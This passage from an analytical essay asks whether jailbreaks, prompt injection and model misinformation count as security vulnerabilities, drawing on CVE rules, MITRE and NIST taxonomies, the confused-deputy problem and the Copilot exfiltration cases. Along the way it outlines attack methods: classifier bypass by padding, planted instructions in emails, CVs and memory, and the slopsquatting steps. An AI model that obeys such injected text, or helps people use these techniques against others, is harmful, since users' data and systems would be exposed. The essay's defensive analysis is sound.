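Copy protection also restricts the customer, who may watch a film on disc but not copy it. The customer owns the disc and the player, which together contain everything needed to show the film. A customer who defeats the protection breaks the publisher's rule but doesn't enter anyone else's computer or see anyone else's data. The publisher may well call this a security failure, but the customer can now do more with the disc.

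The analogy is close for an open model, because the user has the whole model and can remove its refusals, and the developer has no practical way to stop this. It is less close for a chatbot that runs on the developer's computers, because the developer can watch for repeated attempts, change the classifier or close the account, much as the operator of a guarded server could.

The two controls also protect different people. Copy protection mainly protects the publisher's income, whereas the rule against attack code protects strangers. In this respect, a chatbot is more like a colour copier that refuses to copy banknotes. Its owner can copy almost anything else, and the restriction protects shopkeepers who might otherwise accept forged money. If someone tricks the copier into printing a banknote, the obvious complaint is about forgery, and few people would ask whether the copier was secure.

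The word "jailbreak" came to chatbots from phones, where it means removing the manufacturer's restrictions on what software can run. Phone jailbreaks usually depend on a defect in the phone's software, and an attacker may be able to use the same defect against the phone's owner. In that case the defect is a vulnerability, whatever one thinks of the manufacturer's restrictions. Persuading a chatbot to ignore its restrictions in one's own session doesn't by itself give anyone access to another person's session, though similar wording hidden in a document might.

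The phone analogy also provides some support for calling jailbreaks exploits. The CVE Program's exception for promised defences against physical attacks covers products that start up only with components known to be good, and it doesn't exclude attacks by the product's owner. If the owner of such a phone bypasses the check to install different software, a CNA should apparently recognise a vulnerability, even though nobody else's phone or data is affected. So a supplier can create a security policy that restricts its own customer, and a flaw can count as a vulnerability without affecting other users.

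However, the rule is about physical attacks and applies to chatbots only by analogy. The start-up check also has a definite answer, because a component is either on the approved list or not, while a content policy usually leaves room for judgment. The CVE Program has a different rule for controls that can only give a probable answer.

### Whether a list of blocked uses is a promise to detect them

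Until August 2026, under rule 4.1.7 of the CVE Program's *CNA Operational Rules*, a CNA was not supposed to treat what the rule called detection bypass attacks as vulnerabilities. The rule's example of an exception was a product that missed a particular pattern its supplier had explicitly claimed it could detect. An antivirus program would have met the exception if it missed a particular file that its supplier explicitly claimed it could detect, but not if it missed a new virus that the supplier had never mentioned.

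Developers of language models publish lists of what they block, and someone could read such a list as an explicit claim. Anthropic's list for Fable 5 puts ransomware in the category where it intends to block all requests. If a user got Fable 5 to write ransomware, that probably wouldn't meet the exception, for two reasons. First, "ransomware" describes what a program is for, and people can ask for it in countless ways, so it hardly counts as a pattern. Second, Anthropic states only an intention, and elsewhere it considers complete resistance to jailbreaks "probably impossible", so a customer who has read both statements can't reasonably take the list as a guarantee.

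Some claims are more specific. A filter advertised as blocking every answer that contains the word "purple" would clearly have failed if the word got through. Anthropic's claim that a new classifier blocks the technique reported by Amazon in over 99% of cases lies in between. It refers to one technique, but it gives a rate, so a single success doesn't refute it. If the technique got past the classifier 1% of the time, five or more successes in 100 independent attempts would happen only about 0.3% of the time, so a researcher who got five would have good evidence that the claim was false. Under the old rule, that researcher would have had a reasonable argument for calling the failure a vulnerability.

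Under the old exception, a developer that published a detailed list faced a greater risk of a CVE entry than one that published nothing, although customers are better off with the list.

The current version of the rule, 4.1.6, no longer mentions explicit claims. It covers ways to bypass "inherently imperfect detection or exploit mitigation techniques". A CNA should not treat these as vulnerabilities unless, for example, the bypassed technique is "fundamentally ineffective" or its implementation has a specific vulnerability. Classifiers clearly count as imperfect detection. Safety training is harder to place because it involves no separate detector, but holding it to a higher standard would be strange.

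The programme doesn't specify how often a technique has to fail before it counts as fundamentally ineffective. The safety training in Kim and colleagues' "purple" experiment is a possible example, since it failed against adversaries but worked very well for everyone else. If a CNA did find it fundamentally ineffective, the vulnerability would presumably be in the training method, and each successful prompt would be further evidence of it.

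The exception for flawed implementations is easier to apply. Suppose a classifier reads only the first 10,000 characters of a request, while the model reads all of it. A user can then get a forbidden question past the classifier by putting it after a long passage of filler. This is an ordinary bug, and the developer can fix it by having the classifier read the whole request. It would be a much better candidate for a CVE identifier than a prompt that persuades the model to comply, even if both produced the same attack code. Russell's base64 upload is harder to judge. Microsoft's filter seems to have missed a well-known trick, but any filter that looks only at file types will miss some disguised files.

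A published list could still matter under the new rule, because the exceptions are only examples and CNAs still have to judge whether someone has violated a policy or claim. If a supplier determines that its product has a vulnerability, other CNAs should agree, so a developer could largely settle the question by calling jailbreaks vulnerabilities. CNAs also may not refuse an identifier solely because a product uses AI. If a consensus develops around a "Vulnerability-like" issue, the programme must consider changing its rules. Jailbreaks could therefore become vulnerabilities in the CVE Program's sense without any technical change.

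### Misuse, evasion and privilege

NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning does not classify jailbreaks under the three traditional security properties. As Cisco explains, the taxonomy's earlier edition focused on predictive AI, which makes predictions from historical data. It grouped attacks by three goals: breaking availability, violating integrity and compromising privacy. For generative AI, which produces new content, NIST kept these goals and added misuse.

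The reason seems to be that the output of generative AI can itself be useful to an attacker. A model that sorts email produces only a label, such as "spam", which is of little use to anyone attacking it. Slides by Vassilev, who led the work on the taxonomy, describe an integrity violation as causing incorrect output and a privacy compromise as learning about the training data or the model. In Jailbreak, the attack code may be correct, the user needn't learn anything about the model, and the service runs normally, so none of the three traditional goals describes what the user wanted.

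Vassilev's slides define misuse as deliberately circumventing the technical restrictions a system's owner has placed on its use. This definition avoids the problem with Lin and colleagues' broader account, because a user who asks an unrestricted model for disinformation hasn't circumvented anything.

NIST's category gives each side of the dispute some support. A major standards agency lists jailbreaks as attacks, alongside attempts to extract private data. But NIST organises attacks by the "system properties" that attackers seek to compromise, then introduces misuse as an "additional category". It would not have needed that category if jailbreaks harmed one of the traditional properties. If they don't, a jailbreak would probably have to qualify under the second half of the CVE definition, as a violation of a security policy.

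A jailbreak that affected the system would resemble the Tay chatbot incident, which NIST classifies as poisoning, an attack that corrupts what a model learns. Tay updated itself from its conversations, so some users' messages changed the replies others received, whereas in Jailbreak the next customer gets the same model as before.

MITRE's *LLM Jailbreak* uses language that sounds much more like conventional hacking. It is an entry in ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation, is also the secretariat of the CVE Program, which catalogues weaknesses in products. An ATLAS entry describes something attackers do, which doesn't imply a vulnerability. For example, an attacker can send a deceptive email without exploiting any weakness in the mail program.

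MITRE defines a jailbreak as getting a model to ignore, circumvent or override its safety behaviour or guardrails, to obtain outputs it is meant to withhold. An attacker might do this for "Defense Evasion", getting past the guardrails to reveal information or generate harmful content such as malicious commands. That term describes jailbreaks well, but evading a defence is much the same as bypassing imperfect detection, which the CVE Program normally declines to call a vulnerability.

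MITRE's definition also includes changing a model's weights, the numbers that training produced. By that definition, someone who downloads an open model, edits out its refusals and keeps it on their own computer has jailbroken it, though it is hard to find any boundary they have crossed.

MITRE also gives "Privilege Escalation" as a purpose, where an attacker jailbreaks a model to use its tools or perform actions. In conventional security, the term means gaining permissions one wasn't given. The user in Jailbreak gains no permissions, because the chatbot can only produce text.

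A jailbreak can be a breach in the ordinary sense when the model can use tools. Suppose a shop's chatbot can issue refunds, and its system prompt limits them to customers who have returned their goods. A customer who has returned nothing persuades the chatbot to issue a refund anyway. The customer has used the shop's permission to move the shop's money, which is a clear security impact. The shop could prevent this by having the payment software check the record of returns before issuing a refund, so that persuading the chatbot is no longer enough.

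## Prompt injection: when an outsider's text borrows someone else's permissions

The stranger in Email never uses the assistant, unlike the customer who talks a shop's chatbot into a refund. The stranger only sends a message, and the owner's assistant opens the files and sends them out.

### Parties and permissions in the Email case

| Party | May | May not |
|---|---|---|
| Stranger | Send the owner a message | Read the owner's files or direct the assistant |
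| Owner | Read the files, send them to anyone, direct the assistant | (no relevant limit) |
| Assistant | Read mail, open files and send messages on the owner's behalf | Do any of this on someone else's behalf |

The mail and file software can enforce most of this table, but not the last entry. When the assistant opens a file or sends the message, the software checks whether the owner's account has permission, and the account does. Each check is correct, but the stranger still ends up with files that the policy forbids them to see.

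If the owner had asked the assistant to send the same files to the same address, the software would have recorded much the same operations, and nobody would have called it a breach. The two cases differ in whose wishes the assistant carried out.

The stranger's text and the owner's files both cross the boundary between the two people. The text enters legitimately, as something to summarise, but gains a power it should not have when the assistant treats it as an instruction. The files go to someone with no right to them, which is a clear loss of confidentiality.

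The email case therefore meets the CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability, whichever way its second half is read. A product has a weakness, an outsider can exploit it, and the result both harms confidentiality and violates a policy about who may read what. The case still qualifies even though the owner must ask for a summary, because conventional security has always counted attacks that rely on a victim doing something ordinary, such as opening a document.

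If a stranger uses prompt injection to get files they have no permission to have, that is a security problem even if the assistant merely misunderstood a text. A secretary might make the same mistake when a forged letter arrives in the boss's name. Nobody would report a vulnerability in the secretary, but that is because a secretary isn't a product. The office would still have a security problem under Shirey's broader definition, which includes how people operate a system.

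### The confused deputy

Programs were misusing their permissions in this way long before language models. The usual name for such a program, "confused deputy", comes from a short 1988 article by Hardy. *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a post by the software security company Semgrep, applies the story to AI agents and dates the incident to 1977.

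Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run. A user could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded which features of the programming language people used and kept these statistics in a system directory, so the operators gave it permission to write files there. The same directory held the company's billing records.

A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The operating system checked whether the compiler could write there. It could, so the compiler overwrote the billing records.

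Hardy had trouble finding any code to blame. Limiting the compiler to the user's own directory would have blocked users who had good reasons to send output elsewhere. Blocking writes to the system directory would have stopped some users who had legitimate access to it. Protecting only the billing file would have left other sensitive files exposed. The code was correct until the operators added a permission. An email assistant that only summarises can become dangerous in the same way when an administrator lets it send mail.

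Hardy concluded that the compiler "serves two masters". It had authority from the operators to write statistics and from the user to write debugging output, but no way to state which it was using. The assistant in Email also acts for one party with another's authority. The stranger has no authority over the files, so the assistant uses the owner's.

The user supplied a file name, however, and the compiler correctly treated it as one. Security specialists already recognised this kind of failure in a deputy that interpreted its input correctly, so the misreading that seems peculiar to language models isn't essential to it.

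Tymshare's first remedy let the compiler choose which of its two authorities to use for each operation, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and authorise whoever holds them to use it. The operators would give the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and the user would give it one for the debugging output. A user without access to the billing file would have no capability for that file to give the compiler, and knowing the file's name would not help.

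Likewise, when the owner asks for a summary of the day's mail, the owner's software could let the assistant read the inbox and display text, and nothing else. The hidden instructions might still confuse the model, but it couldn't open a file. This works less well for a request such as "deal with my mail", which may require opening files and sending messages. The compiler's programmers could also decide in advance which capability to use for each purpose, whereas an assistant's model often chooses its next action after reading the stranger's text.

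Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, developed what they call the first formal characterisation of freedom from these attacks in terms of a programming language. They relate it to information-flow integrity, which roughly requires that untrusted inputs don't influence trusted operations. By that stricter standard, the assistant fails as soon as the hidden text affects which files it opens, even if another safeguard stops the files from being sent out.

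### How SQL injection works, and how developers prevent it

Prompt injection takes its name from SQL injection, an attack on databases. SQL is a language that programs use to send commands to a database. Suppose a shop's website lets customers look up an order by typing its code, and the policy is that nobody sees an order without knowing the code. A careless program builds the command by joining pieces of text:

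1. An honest customer types `K7Q2`. The program puts this between quotation marks in a command it has ready, which becomes `SELECT * FROM orders WHERE code = 'K7Q2'`. The database returns one order.
2. An attacker types `x' OR '1'='1`. The command becomes `SELECT * FROM orders WHERE code = 'x' OR '1'='1'`.
3. The database takes the quotation mark after the x as the end of the code, and takes what follows as part of the command.
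4. One always equals one, so every order meets the condition, and the attacker sees them all.

The database ran the command correctly. The mistake was in the website's program, which let a visitor write part of the command.

The remedy is a parameterised query. The program sends `SELECT * FROM orders WHERE code = ?` and supplies the visitor's text separately, as a value for the question mark. The database determines the command's structure without using that value. If the attacker types the same thing, the database looks for an order whose code is the whole string `x' OR '1'='1` and presumably finds none. This defence doesn't depend on recognising an attack, so rewording the input doesn't help the attacker.

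A recruiter might use software that prompts a model to check whether a CV meets a job's requirements, and an applicant might hide a sentence in the CV telling the model to approve it. As in SQL injection, the program has combined trusted and untrusted text, but a prompt has no equivalent of the question mark placeholder that keeps untrusted data separate from the commands in a SQL query.

Part of the difficulty comes from the task itself. The shop knows in advance that an order code is never a command, and the database only has to compare it with other codes. A model has to interpret the CV to assess it, so the CV's meaning must be able to affect the answer. Sometimes the user wants the model to obey a document. If the owner in Email says "do what Anna asks in her message", Anna's sentences are legitimate instructions, but the same sentences from a stranger are not, so the wording alone can't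 settle whether the model should follow them.

### The National Cyber Security Centre's argument

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) suggested in 2023 that prompt injection might be the "SQL injection of the future", according to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025). In December 2025, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, David C, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the comparison with this database attack is dangerous because it leads experienced developers to expect a similar fix.

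David C starts with what SQL injection shares with buffer overflows like the one in Overflow. In both, a system handles data as if it were instructions, but the underlying technology distinguishes the two, so a good repair can enforce the distinction. A language model doesn't inherently distinguish them, because "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers can train a model to favour instructions over data, mark the data, or try to detect attacks, but David C describes all of these as laying a distinction over the technology. He therefore thinks it very possible that developers will never eliminate prompt injection as thoroughly as they can eliminate SQL injection.

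He prefers to call a model an "inherently confusable deputy" because he thinks developers can only reduce the likelihood of an attack and the damage it does, whereas they can repair a conventional confused deputy, as Hardy did. Customers should be wary of any product that claims to stop prompt injection. If an organisation can't accept the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool.

"Worse" also has a historical meaning here. SQL injection appeared in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, after many poorly protected websites had come to rely on databases. Developers adopted better habits only after a decade of break-ins. David C fears a similar wave as companies add generative AI to most of their applications, this time with no equivalent of the parameterised query to stop it.

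The argument seems right about models, but it is easily overstated. David C sometimes writes that the risk can't be mitigated and sometimes that there's "a good chance" it never will be properly mitigated. The second claim is better supported. He also recommends safeguards outside the model that don't depend on its judgement. These can completely prevent particular harms, as removing the email assistant's permission to send messages would.

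He quotes one simple rule for such safeguards, which came out of an online discussion between Baibhav Bista and Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection. When a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. If P(x) is the set of actions that x may take, an assistant that reads mail from n senders keeps only:

P(owner) ∩ P(sender₁) ∩ P(sender₂) ∩ … ∩ P(senderₙ)

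In the Email example, the assistant would lose access to the files once it read the stranger's message. It could still show the owner a summary, since the stranger already has permission to show the owner text. Following this rule strictly would make the assistant less convenient, because it couldn't read a client's question and then look up the answer in a private file, which is the sort of thing people buy assistants to do.

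David C calls prompt injection a class of application vulnerability throughout, and never suggests that the lack of a fix makes it something other than a security problem. The CVE definition likewise requires that a weakness be exploitable, but not that it be repairable.

### EchoLeak, SearchLeak and CoSnitch

Microsoft rejected Russell's reports about Copilot partly because nobody had crossed a security boundary. In three other cases, researchers found ways for an outsider to get a Copilot user's data, and Microsoft treated them all as vulnerabilities.

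| | EchoLeak | SearchLeak | CoSnitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE identifier | CVE-2025-32711 | CVE-2026-42824 | CVE-2026-24301 |
| Published | 11 June 2025 | 4 June 2026 | 18 August 2026 |
| Product | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise Search | Copilot Personal |
| What the victim had to do | Nothing beyond normal use | Click a link | Click a link |
| CVSS score | 9.3 | 6.5 | 8.8 |

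**EchoLeak** is the closest to the Email case. An outsider could email an employee and obtain internal data that Copilot could reach on the employee's behalf, such as other emails, spreadsheets and chats. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reported that the startup Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft attempted a fix in April, discovered further problems in May, and had finished fixing the flaw by the time Aim published its findings in June. Microsoft said that no customers had been harmed. *CVE-2025-32711* (INCIBE, 2025), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, gives the score and describes the effect as disclosing information to an "unauthorized attacker".

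According to *EchoLeak* (2025), an academic case study, the attack had to get past a classifier meant to catch injected prompts, a control on links in Copilot's answers, and a restriction on which sites could receive data. Getting past the classifier would not normally count as a vulnerability by itself under the CVE Program's rule on imperfect detection. But the whole attack sent one person's data to another, which the rule does not exempt.

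Microsoft told Goldman that it had updated its products and was adding more layers of defence, but gave no details. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, thought AI agents in general still had the basic flaw, because they use trusted and untrusted data "in the same 'thought process'". He expected a lasting fix to come from redesigning either the models or the applications around them.

**SearchLeak** could expose emails, calendar entries and indexed files, including login codes that were still valid. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* explains that the attacker could reach whatever the signed-in user had permission to see, and nothing more. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) rates the flaw "Critical" on the company's own scale, although its CVSS score of 6.5 is only medium. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw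 Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* reported a score of 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database, but The Next Web found 6.5 there too.

Varonis, the data security company that discovered SearchLeak, combined three weaknesses in the attack. Two were familiar kinds of web bug: a timing error in how Copilot displayed its answers, and a Microsoft service that an attacker could use to send data out. Microsoft blocked the attack on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. McCann (2026) argues in *Microsoft Closes Critical Copilot Attack Path* that the patch did not fix the root cause, since models still have difficulty distinguishing a user's instructions from malicious ones in other people's text.

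That is true of models, but it only partly explains SearchLeak. The third weakness was that a link could submit a request to Copilot as though the victim had typed it. Even a model that could perfectly separate its user's instructions from the contents of documents would have carried out the request, because the application presented the attacker's words as the user's own. The confusion was at least as much in the surrounding software, where Microsoft could fix it, as in the model.

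Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes an attack that involves both kinds of confusion. A link made Copilot act immediately, as if the user had asked it to, and send out data from connected services such as Gmail and Google Drive. The users had authorised Copilot to read those accounts, and Varonis stresses that the Gmail connection was not at fault. The design relied on only the user being able to trigger these connections, but the link let an outsider trigger them too.

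Varonis also found that a web page could plant lasting instructions in Copilot's memory when a user asked Copilot to summarize it. Here the model did treat the page's text as instructions. They stayed active in later conversations, even after a password change, until the user deleted them.

Varonis reported CoSnitch in December 2025, and Microsoft published its record of the vulnerability eight months later. In the record, Microsoft gives the score and says it has "fully mitigated" the vulnerability, but doesn't explain what changed or use the name CoSnitch. Sri Lanka CERT's *Microsoft Copilot Personal One-Click Data Exfiltration Vulnerability (CoSnitch)* (2026) connects the name to the identifier. CoSnitch scores higher than SearchLeak because Microsoft recorded a high impact on integrity and availability as well as confidentiality. Altered memory is a good reason for the integrity rating,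 but the reason for the availability rating is less obvious.

Nobody found evidence that criminals had used any of these flaws. That is reassuring about the damage so far, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether they were vulnerabilities. Microsoft's decision to issue the identifiers itself matters more, because the company had a strong incentive to call the flaws limitations of AI instead. Whether such an identifier applies to the model or to the application around it is a separate question.

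### Willison's distinction and OWASP's grouping

In March 2024, Willison (2024) complained that people kept writing "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* gives his two definitions, which, like Pozo Ramos's glossary entry, distinguish the attacks by target. Willison argues that an attack is prompt injection only if someone has joined trusted and untrusted text, because the name refers to the same mistake that causes SQL injection.

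Experienced practitioners can also misunderstand how jailbreaking relates to prompt injection. Schulhoff (2024), in *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking*, had regarded jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection, and wrote that an online conversation "completely changed my mind".

OWASP's 2025 entry still groups jailbreaking with prompt injection, as Schulhoff once did, because it defines prompt injection by an input's unintended effect on the model. There is a reasonable case for grouping them, since both attacks reach the model as the same kind of text and exploit the same unreliable training. An attacker who hides instructions in a web page may also need jailbreaking techniques to get the model to follow them.

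A defence against prompt injection may not work against jailbreaks. Promptfoo's *Prompt Injection vs Jailbreaking* blames several breaches in 2025 on organisations that defended against both attacks in the same way, though Promptfoo makes testing tools for AI applications and so has an interest in the subject. Taking away the assistant's permission to send messages would have protected the owner in Email, but it would do nothing about Jailbreak, where the chatbot has no such permission and the only result is the forbidden text.

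Willison's distinction is more useful for this purpose, but it doesn't match the distinction between vulnerabilities and other failures. Russell used prompt injection to get Copilot to reveal its system prompt, and Microsoft found that this crossed no boundary. Conversely, suppose a company gives a chatbot everyone's salary records and relies on the model's training to withhold personal information. An employee who uses a jailbreak to get around that training has read colleagues' private data. Knowing the technique helps an investigator decide where to look, but the investigator still has to establish whose permissions the attacker used and what the attacker got.

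### What CWE-1427 names

MITRE maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of the types of mistake that lead to vulnerabilities. Its entry for prompt injection, CWE-1427 ("Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting"), describes a product that builds prompts from outside data in such a way that the model fails to distinguish the data from the developer's instructions.

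This places the weakness in how a product assembles its prompts, and Willison also places it there. A model's willingness to discuss a forbidden subject does not qualify on its own. The entry is less convincing about the remedy its title implies, which is to neutralise the input. A program can neutralise database input by making quotation marks and other special characters harmless, but a prompt has no fixed set of special characters, because an ordinary sentence may work as an instruction. Willison has described research suggesting that models judge whose words they are reading partly by style, so putting labels around the untrusted text is an unreliable substitute.

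Microsoft didn't use CWE-1427 for any of the three Copilot flaws. It filed SearchLeak and CoSnitch under CWE-77, the older category for command injection. INCIBE's entry for EchoLeak also uses CWE-77, while a later version of the record at GCVE, another vulnerability database, uses CWE-74, which covers injection in general. A count of prompt injection vulnerabilities based on CWE-1427 would therefore miss some of the best-known examples. David C links to CWE-441, the entry for the confused deputy. Email could reasonably be filed under both CWE-1427 and CWE-441, since the first describes how the stranger's text gained influence and the second describes the assistant's use of the owner's authority to act on it.

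A product can have the weakness described in CWE-1427 without giving an attacker much to gain. Suppose an assistant summarises public web pages for its user but can't access private files or send anything. Hidden text on a page can't make the assistant leak private files, but it can still let the page's author put a falsehood in the summary the user reads.

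## Misinformation: false statements and the security idea of integrity

An assistant that can only summarise public web pages can still pass a falsehood on to its user. Nobody's secrets leak and the service keeps running, so anyone who wants to call this a security failure will probably appeal to integrity, the remaining property that security traditionally protects:

1. Security protects the integrity of information.
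2. False information lacks integrity.
3. Therefore, a model that gives false information has a security failure.

Both premises sound right, but they use "integrity" in different senses. In the first, it means that nobody has altered the information without authority. In the second, it means something closer to accuracy. Information can have either one without the other. If a pharmacist mistypes a price, the price is wrong, but it has integrity in the first sense as long as nobody tampers with it. If an intruder later corrects the price, it becomes accurate but loses that integrity.

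### Biba's model: who may change what

The first sense has a long history in computer security. An influential early account is MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), which Biba wrote for the United States Air Force. Until then, military work on computer security had concentrated on keeping secrets, and Biba wanted similar rules against sabotage. One of his examples is a database of transport routes. Many unimportant programs need to read it, but very few people should be able to change it, because logistics programs depend on it in a national emergency.

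Biba compares a system with integrity to a person with integrity. We expect such a person to follow some standard consistently, whether or not the standard is good. Likewise, part of a computer system has integrity if it "can be trusted to adhere to a well-defined code of behavior". Someone outside the system must first establish that the part works properly, and Biba's rules then protect it from improper changes.

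One of his proposals, the low-water mark policy, gives an integrity level il(s) to every program s and il(o) to every file o. When a program reads a file, the program's level becomes the lower of the two:

new il(s) = min(il(s), il(o))

The program may modify a file only if the file's level is no higher than its own. A program that starts at the top level and reads a less trusted file can therefore no longer change top-level files. Biba proves that under this policy information can't pass from one file to a higher-level one, however many programs handle it on the way. David C similarly advises reducing an assistant's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. Biba admits that a program can lock itself out of files it needs, and David C's approach has a similar drawback.

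These rules don't require a file to be accurate. An authorised planner can enter the wrong length for a road without breaking them, but a stranger who corrects it breaks them.

Biba seems to care about false data mainly as a means of sabotage, although some of his wording suggests a broader concern. He describes his subject as the "validity" of information and lists "the supplying of false data" among the threats. But he later explains validity as a system's "intended properties", and the false data come from one part of a system trying to change how another part behaves.

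### Clark and Wilson: records that match the world

The integrity argument has better support in a 1987 paper by David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney. They thought military security rules neglected the needs of business. Their paper led to a workshop that October, and Katzke and Ruthberg published the results in *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* (1989). According to a summary in that volume, Clark and Wilson's first rule requires verifying that trusted data are "consistent representations of the real world".

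*Commercial Security*, a page on Cambridge University's computer science site, explains the idea with a stock list, which a company can check by counting its stock. If the list shows 40 boxes and the shelf holds 38, the list fails the test even if no unauthorised person has touched it. Integrity here requires the list to be true, and it can fail without an adversary. The security model is meant to make both honest errors and fraud difficult.

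Its other rules describe how to keep the records accurate. Users may change trusted data only through approved programs, which must leave the records consistent. For example, a bookkeeping program must enter both sides of a transaction or neither. Different people should order goods, receive them and authorise payment. A program that receives untrusted data must validate it or reject it.

This is good evidence that integrity can include accuracy, but only for records that an organisation designates as trusted and has some procedure for checking. Even then, workshop participants had trouble with requiring records to match the real world. One group noted that accounts can balance and still contain an error. Another suggested replacing the first rule with a requirement for procedures that ensure data are in a valid state at some defined time, which drops the reference to the real world. Participants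 generally agreed that the model only partly met the requirement for integrity.

In Clark and Wilson's terms, a chatbot's answer to a parent is more like untrusted data, which a program must validate before using it to change a trusted record. Suppose a hospital lets a model write doses directly into patients' charts, and the model enters one ten times too high. The chart now lacks integrity in their sense, even though nobody attacked the system. But the hospital also broke the rule about untrusted data, and it could have caught this error with a simple program that rejects doses outside the normal range for the patient's weight.

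The integrity argument therefore works for records that somebody has undertaken to keep accurate. It doesn't extend to everything a model says.

### Unprompted errors and propaganda

Whether a model's false statement should count as a security vulnerability depends on its cause. The model may make a mistake on its own, or a user may ask it for propaganda. An outsider may plant falsehoods in its sources, memory or training data, or an attacker may exploit a mistake that the model makes predictably.

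The wrong dose is an unprompted mistake. Biba includes incorrect programs among the internal threats to integrity and considers them more likely than malicious ones. But he leaves them to program verification, which means proving that a program does what its specification requires. Nobody has a specification that gives the correct answer to every medical question, so the model can't be verified this way.

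An unprompted error looks more like a loss of integrity if the parent gives the model the medicine's leaflet and the model misreports the dose. The answer can then be compared with an original, and the error resembles a faulty disk corrupting a file. But no outsider can cause the error or gain from it, so it doesn't meet the CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability. It is a failure of accuracy, possibly a very serious one. OWASP cites Air Canada, which lost a lawsuit because its chatbot misinformed travellers. A court can hold a company responsible for a false statement without deciding whether the company's security failed.

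Propaganda is different because the model does what its user wants. Suppose someone asks for fifty fake eyewitness accounts of a riot. If the developer forbids this and the user gets around the refusal, that is a jailbreak, and the doubts about jailbreaks apply. If the developer allows it, the model is like a word processor that a fraudster uses to make fake invoices. The accounts may deceive many people, but they don't alter anyone's data without permission. Whether the text is false also matters little here, since people can make propaganda from carefully selected facts.

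The fake accounts could still cause a security problem if the user plants them somewhere that other people's models treat as a trusted source.

### Recommendation poisoning

Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were trying to plant favourable statements about themselves in the memories of people's AI assistants. It calls this "AI Recommendation Poisoning". Many assistants store facts about their users and use them in later conversations, so a planted statement could affect a recommendation weeks later.

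The method uses the "Summarize with AI" buttons on some websites. Clicking one opens the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request to summarize the page and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. The visitor's click submits the company's words as if they were the visitor's own, which is a form of prompt injection.

Microsoft's researchers spent 60 days reviewing links to AI assistants in email traffic and found over 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. All the companies were real businesses, not hackers or scammers. Several prompts promoted health or financial sites, and one came from a security vendor. Microsoft traced the practice to freely available tools, whose makers advertise them as an "SEO growth hack for LLMs". SEO, or search engine optimisation, means adapting a website so that search engines rank it higher.

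These figures count attempts. Microsoft says the attempts varied in effectiveness between assistants and over time, and that in multiple cases it could no longer reproduce behaviours previously reported in Copilot. It doesn't estimate how many assistants stored the instructions. Its most alarming examples, such as a business that loses its reserves after a poisoned assistant recommends cryptocurrency, are hypothetical. The study is good evidence that companies are trying this, but weak evidence of how much harm they have done.

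A successful attempt is a clear breach of integrity in Biba's sense, because the website changes what the assistant remembers without the authority to do so. The user has that authority, but clicked the button only to get a summary.

The planted statement doesn't have to be false. If a bakery uses such a button to plant the claim that it sells the best bread in town, it has changed the memory of a user's assistant without permission, even if the claim is true. If the bakery sells terrible bread and makes the same claim on its own website, an assistant may repeat the falsehood to a user, but the bakery has the right to decide what its website says, so this is closer to ordinary advertising. Microsoft compares recommendation poisoning both to manipulating search results and to adware, which is software that forces advertisements on a user. Adware seems the better comparison because it also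 changes something that belongs to the user.

Training data raise a similar question. OWASP defines data poisoning as manipulating a model's data to introduce vulnerabilities, backdoors or biases. An intruder who alters a developer's stored data clearly violates its integrity. It is harder to classify someone who posts falsehoods on their own website, hoping a developer will collect them along with millions of other pages. The author had permission to post, and the developer chose to use the page. Biba would probably call this an indirect threat, where harm comes from using data that a malicious party prepared.

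If we applied his low-water mark policy strictly, a model would have the integrity level of the least trusted page in its training data:

il(model) = min(il(page₁), il(page₂), …, il(pageₙ))

Any model trained on the open web would then start at or near the lowest integrity level, and its output could not change an important record without an independent check. This is probably too strict for most purposes, though it is close to how Clark and Wilson would treat untrusted data.

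### Invented software packages

Programmers usually rely on packages, ready-made code that other people have published in a public registry such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. A model that helps with programming will often suggest installing a package, and sometimes no package of that name exists.

Spracklen and co-authors measured how often this happens in a study presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. They tested 16 models on around 40,000 programming questions, some from the website Stack Overflow and others written by language models (*PackMonitor*, 2026). *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) reports that, across 576,000 code samples, an average of 5.2% of the package references from commercial models were invented, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. It also reports that the models invented 205,474 different names in total.

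An attacker can exploit these inventions as follows:

1. The attacker asks models many programming questions and records the nonexistent packages that they recommend.
2. The attacker publishes a malicious package under one of those names. Anyone with an email address can do this, and neither PyPI nor npm reviews a user's first upload.
3. A developer asks a model a similar question, and the model recommends the same name.
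4. The developer installs the package, and the attacker's code runs on the developer's computer.

This attack, called slopsquatting, is a variant of typosquatting, in which the attacker registers a likely misspelling of a popular package's name and waits for someone to type it.

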